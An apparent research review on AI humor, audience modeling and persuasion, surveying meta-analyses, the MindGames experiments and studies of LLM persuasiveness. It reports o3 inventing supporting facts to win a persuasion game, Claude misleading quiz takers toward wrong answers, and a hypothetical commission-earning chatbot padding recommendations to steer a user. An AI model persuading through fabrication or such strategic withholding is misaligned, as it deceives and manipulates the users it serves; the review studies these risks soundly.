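People can read the same jokes and reach opposite conclusions about them. *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, described a Slack channel with a version of Claude "trained to solve humor". Coxon recalled that colleagues said they had solved it and that he replied, "No, you haven't." His account includes no jokes or ratings, so it doesn't show who was right. The colleagues may have been judging the model by its best jokes and Coxon by its typical ones.

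A very unreliable joker can still produce plenty of good examples. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 happens to be a brilliant situational joke, and that a chatbot writes 10 million replies:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 brilliant jokes.

If a chatbot produced 1,000 good examples of unprompted humor, users could share a new one every day for more than two years. A chatbot that was 100 times better would produce 100,000, but someone who saw only the ten most popular examples from each would have trouble telling the two apart.

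A random sample of 3,000 replies from each would be enough to distinguish the two chatbots easily. The better one should produce about 30 brilliant jokes, while the worse one should average 0.3, with about a 74% chance of producing none.

Researchers would also need to count failed attempts, because step 2 is about speakers who are reliably funny, and the shared examples don't show how often a chatbot fails. If the worse chatbot made its 1,000 good jokes in 100,000 attempts, it succeeded 1% of the time, which luck could plausibly explain. If it tried only 2,000 times, it succeeded half the time, which would be impressive for a comedian.

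Even examples that Anthropic selects itself can come from the wrong model. The day after publishing the system card, the company removed a quotation from the section containing the puns and Slack comments because the quotation had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

### System prompts and users who joke first

A screenshot of a funny reply usually leaves out the system prompt, which may have included an instruction to be witty. The Slack bot's instructions encouraged wit only lightly, but a business could instruct its chatbot to tease every customer. Researchers who study unprompted humor would have to record the system prompt or use a model without one.

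Users also set the tone. OpenAI tells its models to be professional by default but lets users change this through how they write, so a greeting of "yooooooooo" should get a casual reply. Anthropic observes that Mythos Preview often adopts the user's style. A chatbot that jokes with a joking user may therefore just be continuing a pattern, as the larger Llama models did when they made more puns after reading two.

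This could affect the evidence a great deal. Suppose that 20% of users joke first and get a joke in 10% of the replies they receive, while everyone else gets one in 1%. If all users receive the same number of replies, the share of jokes that go to users who joked first is

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.71.

Those users are probably also the most likely to laugh and to share the result, so an even larger proportion of the published examples would come from them.

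An experimenter could separate the user's tone from the facts she provides. In one version, the user would tell the story of the spice rack as a joke. In the other, she would say plainly that she had organized her spices instead of starting her tax return. Both versions contain the facts the model needs to joke, "What's due this time?" If it made the joke only after the funny version, her tone would have prompted it, though the model could still be showing good judgment about whom it is safe to tease.

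### The user or the rater

Preference training fits a chatbot's replies to the choices of human raters. Anthropic says it works with paid crowd workers who help with "preference selection", among other tasks. One hypothesis is that a model has learned to amuse these raters rather than the person reading its jokes, and that users laugh to the extent that they resemble the raters.

A rater and a user can experience the same joke differently. A rater who reads the conversation in one sitting may see the spice rack and the bookshelf within a minute of each other, while the user has had half an hour to forget the earlier mention. The rater also knows nothing about the user beyond the text. Training on raters' choices would therefore tend to favor jokes a stranger can follow, and a joke that only the user would appreciate might lose to a blander reply.

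Some earlier results fit this hypothesis but do not test it directly. Qwen3-8B learned to write jokes that its judge rated highly, but the judge was a model rather than a person. Tikhonov and Ivanov's predictions became less accurate with a new audience, but the two did not examine how raters had shaped a chatbot's humor.

The hypothesis may also distinguish too sharply between raters and users as audiences. A careful rater might choose the reply that would suit the user, even if the rater prefers a different kind of joke. Training on such choices would reward a model for adapting to users, but only to the extent that raters can predict what those users would like.

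To test the hypothesis, researchers could compare a model before and after preference training. Both versions would joke with users in ordinary conversations. The users would rate the jokes, as would new raters from the pool that supplied the training data. The numbers below are invented.

| Average rating | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Users | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

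This pattern would suggest that training had mostly fitted the jokes to the raters. If both groups' ratings rose by 2.0, the model might have learned to adapt to its users, or the users might share the raters' taste. Recruiting users who differ from the raters in age or nationality would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that had learned only the raters' taste should amuse such users less.

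## Experiments on whether humor makes messages more persuasive

Step 4 of the argument is about using the same knowledge of a listener to joke and to persuade. A joke might also help a persuader more directly, by making the message around it more convincing. For example, a chatbot could urge the user with the spice rack to start her tax return by joking about it or by telling her the deadline. Many experiments have compared humorous and serious messages, nearly always with jokes that people wrote.

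### How much humor helps on average

*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combines the results of 89 studies and reports each effect as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if humor makes no difference. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who received the humorous message scores higher than a randomly chosen person who received the serious version. This chance would be 50% if humor had no effect.

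| Outcome | Correlation | Chance that the humor recipient scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.13 | 57% |
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 63% |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | 57% |
| Intentions to act | 0.09 | 55% |

The percentages assume two groups of equal size whose scores follow a bell curve. The correlation then converts into *d*, the gap between the group averages in standard deviations:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.26 for *r* = 0.13.

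A gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation is small. Humor seems to improve learning more than it changes people's minds, and it has the least effect on what they intend to do.

Other choices about how to write a message make about as little difference as humor does. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, analyzed 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or use strong language, and found a typical correlation of about 0.10. They calculated a correlation of 0.119 for humor, using Walter and colleagues' data. The correlation for offering more evidence was higher, at 0.225.

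The effect of humor also varies widely between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken estimate that a new study's effect could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50. If the effects follow a bell curve, humor would make the message less persuasive in roughly three of every ten new studies.

Humor may help less with health messages. *Increasing the willingness to participate in organ donation through humorous health communication* (Betsch, Schmid-Küpke et al., 2020) reports that earlier health experiments, with one exception, found no advantage for humorous messages over serious ones. *Health message outcomes of humor appeals*, a review of 62 experiments, gives a more positive account of humor's effects on attitudes and behavior but cautions against joking about severe illnesses.

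Walter and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that persuasion rises with the intensity of the humor up to a point and then falls. If this pattern holds, a model that became much funnier could become less persuasive. But the meta-analysis compared different studies, so something else about the most intensely humorous messages might explain the fall. Miczo and Zhao, in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most simply compared one humorous item with one serious item, which makes it hard to tell which feature of a joke matters.

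### Attention and liking

People have to notice a message before it can persuade them, and humor attracts attention. *Humor in Social Media Health Communication* (Hu, Ngai and Koon, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of health messages from professionals and institutions. Of the 19 studies that looked at engagement, such as views, likes and shares, 18 found that humorous messages got more of it.

One experiment in the review tracked people's eyes as they read false claims about the HPV vaccine and corrections of those claims. Humor drew more attention to both, and the extra attention made the false claims less credible. This advantage probably matters less for a chatbot, because users who ask a question will usually read the answer anyway.

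In another experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, humorous posts about precautions such as hand washing made readers like the source more, which improved their attitudes and intentions. But people can like a source without trusting it. In *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy*, Jonas and Taddicken had German listeners rate a voice-based AI while it presented scientific information. Its trustworthiness ratings dropped briefly when it was humorous, which the researchers link to an expectation that science should be neutral.

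### Counterarguing

Understanding a joke takes some effort, so it might leave people with less capacity for counterarguing, which means thinking of objections to a message while taking it in.

Betsch and colleagues tested this using a medical comedy show that one of them, the German doctor and comedian Eckart von Hirschhausen, performed in Erfurt and Leipzig. Only the Erfurt show included a humorous ten-minute segment on organ donation. The researchers surveyed 3,964 audience members. Attitudes toward donation improved more in Erfurt, where 58% took a leaflet with a donor card, compared with 50% in Leipzig. People who found the segment funnier reported slightly less counterarguing (a correlation of −0.08).

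However, the Erfurt audience heard new information as well as jokes, so the researchers ran a second study in which 144 people listened to von Hirschhausen present the same facts in either a humorous or a neutral podcast. Listeners rated the humorous podcast 5.24 out of 7 for funniness and the neutral one 2.29. But attitudes, intentions and knowledge improved about equally in both groups, and 20% of each group took a leaflet. Only fears about donation fell more after the humorous podcast.

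Listeners who found their podcast funnier counterargued somewhat less, but the researchers found no significant effect of humor on attitudes through reduced counterarguing. They acknowledge that the study may have been too small, since detecting a slightly weaker effect than they had planned for would have required 260 people. The listeners also sat in cubicles with headphones on, so there was little chance for humor to increase persuasion by getting their attention.

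### Reactance

Reactance is the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose. A joke might soften a demand or make it insulting.

In *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, Richards, Curcio and Hall (2025) showed 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 a post that appeared to come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some posts politely asked readers to get vaccinated, and others told them they "MUST" do so. Half the posts of each kind included a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child didn't need to worry about what was in the vaccine.

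The joke affected reactance in two opposite ways. It lowered reactance by 0.17 on a standardized scale because people found it funny, but raised it by 0.33 regardless of how funny they found it. The net effect was

0.33 − 0.17 = 0.16,

so the joke left people slightly more resistant. The researchers suspect that it made the CDC seem flippant. It also did nothing to make the forceful wording feel less threatening.

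A much funnier joke might not have solved the problem. Each extra point of funniness lowered reactance by about 0.07, so canceling the direct effect would have taken a gain of

0.33 / 0.07 ≈ 4.7 points.

Posts without the joke averaged 2.08 out of 7 for funniness, so the joke would have needed a nearly perfect score.

Even the benefit of being funny is uncertain. The researchers randomly assigned the joke, but not how funny people found it. Someone who already favors vaccination may enjoy a joke about vaccine fears more and also resist the message less. Perceived funniness and low reactance would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

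### "Just a joke"

People can also dismiss a humorous message as just a joke, which researchers call message discounting. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (Droog and Burgers, 2024) tested this and other reactions in six experiments with 3,139 people. Participants read a short invented transcript about climate change, student debt or Brexit. In one humorous version, the comedian Trevor Noah compared student debt to herpes because it stays with you for life. In the serious version, he said many borrowers would still be paying in middle age.

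| Reaction to the humorous version | Effect on agreement with the message |
|---|---|
| Found it funnier | More agreement |
| Felt less angry | More agreement |
| Discounted it more | Less agreement |
| Felt less worried | Less agreement |

These reactions worked against each other, so humor had no clear overall effect on attitudes. An average near zero can therefore hide several real effects. The result for discounting was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, which was that people who took the message as a joke would argue with it less and so agree with it more.

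Reducing worry does not always help a persuader. A joke might make the user with the spice rack feel better about her taxes but also make the deadline seem less urgent.

Some researchers have proposed a sleeper effect, in which a humorous message becomes more persuasive with time because people eventually stop discounting it. They forget that they heard the point as a joke but still remember the point. Walter and colleagues found no support for this across studies. Consistent with that finding, attitudes in both groups of Betsch and colleagues' podcast study were still better after four weeks than at the start, but they were no better in the humorous group than in the other.

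### Different audiences

*When Humor Appeals Fail and When They Succeed* (2025), a study led by Nicholas Carcioppolo at the University of Miami, divides audiences into four groups by whether they favor the behavior a message recommends and whether that attitude comes from their values.

| Group | Attitude | Based on values? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiators | Unfavorable | Yes | May take the joke as a personal attack |
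| Compliers | Unfavorable | No | May go along under social pressure |
| Reasoners | Favorable | No | May need a nudge or a reason |
| Identifiers | Favorable | Yes | May act without any message |

In *Understanding the many uses of humor* (Gutierrez, 2026), participants saw advertisements such as a mocking one for an invented coffee brand, which read, "There is no such thing as strong coffee. Just Weak People." Another promoted flu vaccination with a joke about free microchips, a reference to a conspiracy theory about vaccines. Identifiers found the humor funniest in every setting, and differentiators found it least funny.

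The people who laugh most are therefore often those who need the least persuading. Carcioppolo recommends targeting compliers and reasoners, whose attitudes are easier to change. A chatbot that learned only from users' laughter might become best at amusing people who already agree with it.

In a similar result from Hu and colleagues' review, humorous corrections of false claims about the HPV vaccine worked best on people already convinced it was safe. Responses to humorous health messages also varied with people's politics, their trust in the source and how serious they thought the danger was. In one set of focus groups, Australian teenage girls called humorous health messages "uncool" and said the senders were trying too hard.

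Knowing the audience can therefore be worth more than having a better joke. Suppose that a joke raises agreement by 6 points among half of the listeners and lowers it by 4 points among the rest. These numbers are invented. If everybody hears the joke, the average change is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 point.

If only the first half hears it, the average change is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 points.

The persuader triples the gain by not joking with the wrong people. GPT-5 sometimes lacked this kind of restraint in *LikeBench*, where it joked with simulated users who disliked humor. But the persuader may only need to model the group a person belongs to. Asking someone whether she plans to get a flu shot, and why, could be enough to tell whether she is an identifier or a differentiator.

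O'Keefe and Hoeken's results suggest that such rules would still be unreliable. Across the message choices for which they had enough data, they looked at 93 cases that specified one condition, such as a type of audience or message. In 90 of them, a new study could plausibly find that the choice made the message either more or less persuasive. The same was true in 211 of the 214 cases that specified two conditions. A model of the specific listener might predict a joke's effect better, but comparisons between groups cannot test this.

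### Robots and chatbots

*Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* (Ushijima, Satake and Kanda, 2024) tested whether a security robot could use humor to stop people from cutting in line. Professional writers supplied 500 humorous phrases, and online raters judged how well each would work in various simulated situations. One phrase, which asked the offender to set a good example because "the little ones" were watching, scored 6 out of 7 when the offender was a woman and 4 when the offender was a young boy alone.

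The researchers then trained a program to predict these scores. Its average squared error shows how much each kind of information helped.

| Information used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None (always predicts the average score) | 2.085 |
| The phrase | 1.899 |
| The phrase and the situation | 1.846 |
| The phrase, the situation and predicted discomfort | 1.805 |

The phrase alone accounts for about two-thirds of the total improvement. The situation, mainly who had cut in line, accounts for about a fifth, so knowing the audience helped much less than knowing the joke. The description of the situation included only a few facts, such as whether the offender was with a child, and a richer one might have helped more.

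In the final test, 350 people watched videos and imagined that they had cut in line. They rated how likely the robot's words were to stop them, giving the humorous phrases an average of 5.27 out of 7 and the ordinary requests 4.65. However, the program had picked humorous phrases that it predicted would work well, while the ordinary requests were the ones writers suggested most often. Choosing the ordinary requests just as carefully might have removed the difference. The study also did not measure whether anyone would leave a real line.

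Few experiments vary the humor in a chatbot's persuasive messages, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether the jokes changed anyone's mind. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that language models can already out-persuade standard campaign advertisements, so the question is whether jokes would make them more persuasive.

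In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that used GPT-4o to recommend films to 172 people in one of five styles: aggressive humor, friendly humor, self-deprecating humor, seriousness, or no assigned personality. They measured users' enjoyment and satisfaction, not whether users watched the films, but the chatbot could be adapted to test whether humor makes messages more persuasive.

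A test of persuasion would need many more people. With two equal groups, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* is approximately

*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

For the average effect of humor, *d* = 0.26, this gives about 460 people in total. Dregger and colleagues had 31 to 39 people in each group.

In *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write stories in which an older person makes progress with a health habit. Thirty-one adults aged 61 to 82 each read four stories, two of them based on the reader's own goals and difficulties. One of those two and one of the other two were humorous.

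Personalization raised ratings of relevance by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale and ratings of relatability by 0.40. Humor had no significant effect on ratings of relevance, relatability, empathy, understanding or authenticity, although separate raters confirmed that the humorous stories were funnier. One participant who generally liked humor complained that some stories were "trying to be funny and clever".

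These results suggest that knowing about a reader may help a persuader more than being funny does. But the evidence is limited, because most ratings were near the top of the scale and nobody measured whether the readers changed their habits. Quan and colleagues cite another study in which a humorous chatbot increased younger adults' physical activity over ten days by keeping them engaged. A single-session experiment would not detect that benefit if it comes from people returning to a chatbot they enjoy.

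## Experiments on whether models need to understand a listener to persuade

Step 4 of the argument assumes that a persuader does better by working out what the listener believes and wants. This seems true of children, since those who understand other people's feelings tend to argue more persuasively. But a persuader can also succeed with a good general argument, a confident tone or a long list of facts. To find out whether a language model needs to understand its listener to persuade them, researchers have to control what the model knows about that listener. Moore and colleagues did this with a game called MindGames.

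### How the game works

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals on a subject such as AI policy. Each proposal may raise, lower or not affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of them and has its own preferences.

In the researchers' worked example, the target likes safety, speed and trust, and at first prefers proposal C. It does not know four things:

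- A would speed up development.
- C would reduce safety.
- B would speed up development.
- B would increase public trust.

Suppose a proposal gains a point for each increase the target knows about and loses one for each decrease. For the example to work, C must start one point ahead of A and B.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five effects it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
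| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing the facts about A and C while keeping quiet about B. Revealing everything loses the game. The right choice of facts also depends on the target's preferences, because a target who disliked fast development would count the fact about A against it.

In the "revealed" version, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, so a single well-chosen message can win. In the "hidden" version, winning reliably requires planning theory of mind, because the persuader must ask what the target thinks and predict how each fact would change the target's choice.

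### Results with a bot and with people

Moore and colleagues tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, with three kinds of target. In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, people played the target with preferences the researchers assigned, and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, people acted on their own views, which the researchers had measured with a survey.

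| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

The figures for people against the bot come from 124 players in an earlier study by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*

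o3's 6% in the hidden games against the bot is about what a persuader could achieve by revealing facts at random. If a persuader picks one of the nine effects at random *n* times, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both helpful ones. o3 revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game, and five facts picked at random would win 7.4% of the time. Human persuaders revealed only 2.5 on average. Two or three facts picked at random would win 2% to 5% of the time, but people won 29%, so they must have chosen their facts much better than chance.

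In one hidden game, o3 began by arguing that A would speed up development and raise public trust. It did not ask whether the bot wanted those things until its fourth message, and the bot replied that it disliked both.

The earlier study suggests that models fail partly because they don't ask questions. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, won 20% of its hidden games with the standard instructions. It won 60% after reading an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. A hint that it could ask about preferences did not help. Moore and colleagues ran only 20 games of each variant, but the large improvements suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once it had them. GPT-4o also asked more questions in the altered games but did not win more of them.

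### Persuading people without asking about them

o3 did much better against people in the hidden games, even though it almost stopped asking questions. The table gives the average number per hidden game of questions about the target's knowledge or preferences, and of facts revealed.

| Target | o3's questions | o3's facts | People's questions | People's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
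| People with assigned preferences | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own views | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The researchers calculated how the bot would have responded to the same facts. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3 persuaded 51% of the human targets but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. Both therefore usually persuaded people in ways that would not have worked on the bot.

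One reason is that people are more cooperative than the bot. They volunteered what they knew and wanted, and they may have accepted the persuader's choice when two proposals seemed equally good. The bot always kept its first choice in a tie. This flexibility did not make people's decisions worse. They made the same choice the bot would have made in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%.

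o3 also went beyond the facts of the game. In a revealed game about ocean energy, one target wrote that the health of the oceans mattered most. o3 replied that B's turbines would act as reefs and raise local biodiversity by more than 20%. The other player had asked about none of this, and the game's description of the proposals included no reefs or percentages. o3 was responding to what this listener cared about, much as "What's due this time?" responds to the spice rack, but it supported its case with invented details.

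### Two readings of MindGames

Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without having planning theory of mind. o3 showed no sign of that ability against the bot, yet it persuaded people at least as often as human persuaders did. On this reading, a model could be a dangerous persuader even if it were very bad at understanding its listener.

The results also suggest that information about a listener can make a model much more persuasive. Revealing the bot's knowledge and preferences raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. With people's own views, it rose from 43% to 94%. A chatbot that learned a lot about a user while joking with her might gain a similar advantage.

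The increase against the bot is large and comes from about 200 games in each condition. The evidence from people is much weaker, because the 94% is 17 wins in 18 games. o3 had completed 83 revealed games with people acting on their own views, but the researchers excluded 65 of them because the target's first choice did not match the preferences inferred from the survey. With those games included, the difference between o3's hidden and revealed games was no longer significant (*p* = 0.127). The increase from 51% to 66% with assigned preferences was not significant either. However, o3's lead over human persuaders in the revealed games was significant with or without the exclusions.

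The failure against the bot may also have other explanations. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have had trouble planning over several turns or may have expected a more cooperative partner. The bot also relied on GPT-4o to recognize facts in the persuader's messages. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that contained a fact, so the bot may not have registered the right fact when some persuaders revealed it.

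The two readings are compatible, since information about a listener can help a persuader who could also manage without it. For humor, the important difference is between using information and seeking it. The joke about the bookshelf uses something the user volunteered, so it is evidence of the ability o3 showed in the revealed games, but not evidence that the chatbot would have asked her anything. A chatbot that tried a mild joke to find out whether she minded teasing, then adjusted its next remark to her reaction, would come closer to doing what the hidden games require.

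### Tests with later models

No published study appears to have repeated MindGames with a model newer than o3. Two studies from 2026 test parts of the same ability.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the Sally-Anne task so that a model had to create beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that her marble is in the basket, the model could let her see it there, send her out of the room and then move it to the box. Harder goals involved one person's beliefs about another person's beliefs, or several beliefs at once.

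The researchers gave six models 600 tasks, 440 of which involved at least one false belief. GPT-5 succeeded on 80% of those 440, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human participants scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 also succeeded on 74 of the 102 tasks for which it had wrongly answered questions about a story with the same outcome. A question-and-answer test can therefore underestimate what a model can do when it acts.

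These results show that at least one model newer than o3 can plan how to give somebody a particular belief. But the characters went wherever the model sent them, and their beliefs depended only on what they saw. The model did not have to discover anyone's preferences or overcome any resistance, so the task is more like the revealed version of MindGames than the hidden one. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's when the researchers moved the same goals to a different setting, such as from a hotel to a military base. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely partly on associations between words rather than on a single general ability.

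The other study tests whether models can keep their own knowledge separate from someone else's. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and the same list of four words. To win, the copies had to choose the same word without communicating. For a chef and a gardener, the words might be "knife", "rake", "herbs" and "time".

| What the players know | Best choice for both | Reason |
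|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "Herbs" | It relates to both |
| Only the chef knows the other's profession | "Rake" | The gardener cannot know to accommodate a chef |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "Time" | It relates to neither |

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the best word almost every time in the first two situations. When just one player knew the other's profession, most of the other 13 models did so in only 20% to 30% of games. That is still better than random guessing, which would make both players pick the best word in one game out of 16. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. In that situation, the most common mistake was to choose the word that suited the player's own profession.

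A chatbot that made the same mistake would tell the spice-rack joke to the user's brother, even though he had not heard the story. The study covers only ten sets of words, and most of the models were small. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios, which may have made their intended answers easier for it to find.

### Models against human persuaders

Most studies of persuasion by models do not control what the persuader knows about the listener, so they can measure how persuasive a model is but give only indirect evidence about why.

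In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. Each of the ten questions had two possible answers, and the chat partner had to argue for the right one on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human chat partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

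| Persuader argued for | Quiz takers agreed with Claude | Quiz takers agreed with a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Either answer | 67.5% | 59.9% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Quiz takers got 62.4% right when a person was misleading them and 55.1% right when Claude was.

Neither the human nor the AI persuaders started with any information about the quiz taker, and arguing about trivia requires little such information. Liu and colleagues instead looked at wording to explain Claude's lead. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and used more absolute terms such as "completely" and "totally". Of five features the researchers tested together, only these terms helped explain the lead. But DeepSeek-V3 used them even more often and was not significantly more persuasive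 than people overall, so confident wording cannot be the whole explanation.

Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about 1 point per question, which leaves

13 − 9 × 1 = 4 points

by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once a quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, she agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders suffered no such loss. A persuader who noticed the listener's growing distrust might have tried to win her back. Claude either did not notice or did not manage it.

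*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including the Claude experiment, with 17,422 participants in total. It found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people, with a standardized difference of 0.02 in the models' favor (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who heard from a model would be more persuaded than one who heard from a human about 50.6% of the time.

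Results varied widely between the studies behind this average. The average is also out of date, because the search ended in May 2025 and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It provides little evidence about audience modeling, because only one of the seven studies gave a model personal information about its listeners.

### Personal information or more facts

In that one study, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people after receiving personal information about them. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4%, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without such information. These figures appear to describe the same result, since

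0.644 / (1 − 0.644) = 1.81.

The comparison changes both the debater and the information available. GPT-4 had personal information and the human debater did not, so some or all of the advantage could come from GPT-4 being a better debater. To measure the effect of the information, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it.

A much larger project on political persuasion made that kind of comparison. It involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three ways of personalizing the conversations:

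1. The prompt included the participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it.
2. Developers trained the model on conversations that came with participants' opinions, reasons and nine personal details, such as age and party.
3. A second model used the same information to select the reply most likely to persuade.

Personalization helped, but much less than using larger models and training them to persuade. The changes that increased persuasion most also tended to increase information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The researchers suggest that this density is a major source of AI's persuasive power.

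This is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that a model persuades mainly by understanding its listener. The prompt in the first method included the person's own reasons, which a model could use to tailor its arguments. For example, someone who opposes a tax because it would hurt her small business has practically told the persuader what to address. Yet a generic conversation full of factual claims was nearly as effective.

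The evidence that the facts themselves are persuasive is less direct. Training a model to persuade may change its tone, confidence and organization as well as the number of claims it makes. Fact-checkable claims can also be false. In MindGames, persuaders who revealed more of the nine effects were not significantly more successful after the researchers controlled for message length and who was persuading. With assigned preferences, longer messages were associated with less success. But the researchers counted only revealed effects of the proposals, so they would have missed many of the extra details that o3 invented.

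Other results on personalization are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to people's personalities or values can outperform generic ones, while other large studies find that tailoring adds little to a strong generic prompt. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation requests written for the reader's demographic group, for a different group or for anyone. Correctly tailored requests raised more than generic ones only in the second of two experiments. Requests tailored to the wrong group did worst in both.

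A persuader who is unsure about a listener may therefore do better with a generic message. Suppose that tailoring a message correctly adds 2 points to its effect, and tailoring it wrongly subtracts 4. These numbers are invented. If the persuader is right about the listener with probability *p*, tailoring pays only when

2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means that *p* must be greater than two-thirds. Good audience modeling includes recognizing when a guess about the listener is too uncertain to use.

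Many of these studies also tailor messages to groups rather than individuals. None of the experiments measured the effect of tailoring messages using what a chatbot learns about a person over months of conversation, which could be stronger than the weak effect of demographic tailoring.

### Training models to persuade

If understanding the listener helps a model persuade, training it to understand listeners should make it more persuasive. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Should Be Double-Blind*, started from a difference between getting someone to act and stopping her. To go to the post office, a person must both believe that it is open and want to go. Changing either the belief or the desire is enough to keep her at home. A persuader may therefore need to know more about someone to get her to act than to stop her.

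The researchers had one language model play a person with hidden beliefs and desires while another tried to infer them and persuade her. In one conversation, the simulated person wanted a relaxing holiday, but the persuader kept talking about her budget. A third model, which had access to the right answer, pointed out the mistake. The researchers produced 6,275 conversations this way and used some as examples for other models. Four graduate students judged the resulting conversations more persuasive than ones based on an existing collection.

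Nobody measured whether the conversations changed a real person's mind. The corrections also gave the persuader help it would not have with a real user. The new examples may have been better for other reasons, such as more natural dialogue, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of inferring beliefs and desires.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their training on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how to influence someone by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose that 30% of accountants would suit the user with the unfinished tax return, and that she will hire one only if the chance of a good match is at least 50%. A chatbot that earns a commission knows which accountants would suit her. If it recommends only those, she will hire 30% of the accountants it considers. If it also recommends an equal number of unsuitable ones, the chance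 that a recommended accountant suits her is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.50.

She will then hire 60%, even if she knows how the chatbot chooses. But if she requires a 75% chance, she will hire no one under the same strategy, and the chatbot can recommend only 40%, because 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. In this theory, the best message depends on what the listener already believes and how much it takes to convince her.

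Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to shift another model's position on debate topics. The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to other listener models. However, all the listeners in training were language models. Forty-five people checked transcripts and generally found the simulated listener's changes of opinion reasonable, but the trained model did not try to persuade them.

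The training may have taught the small model to reason about its listener, or only which arguments tend to persuade language models, much as Qwen3-8B learned which jokes GPT-4.1 would reward. A swap test on simulated listeners with different beliefs about the same topic could distinguish these possibilities. Repeating it with people would show whether the skill transfers beyond language models.

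## Humor and the testing of manipulation risk

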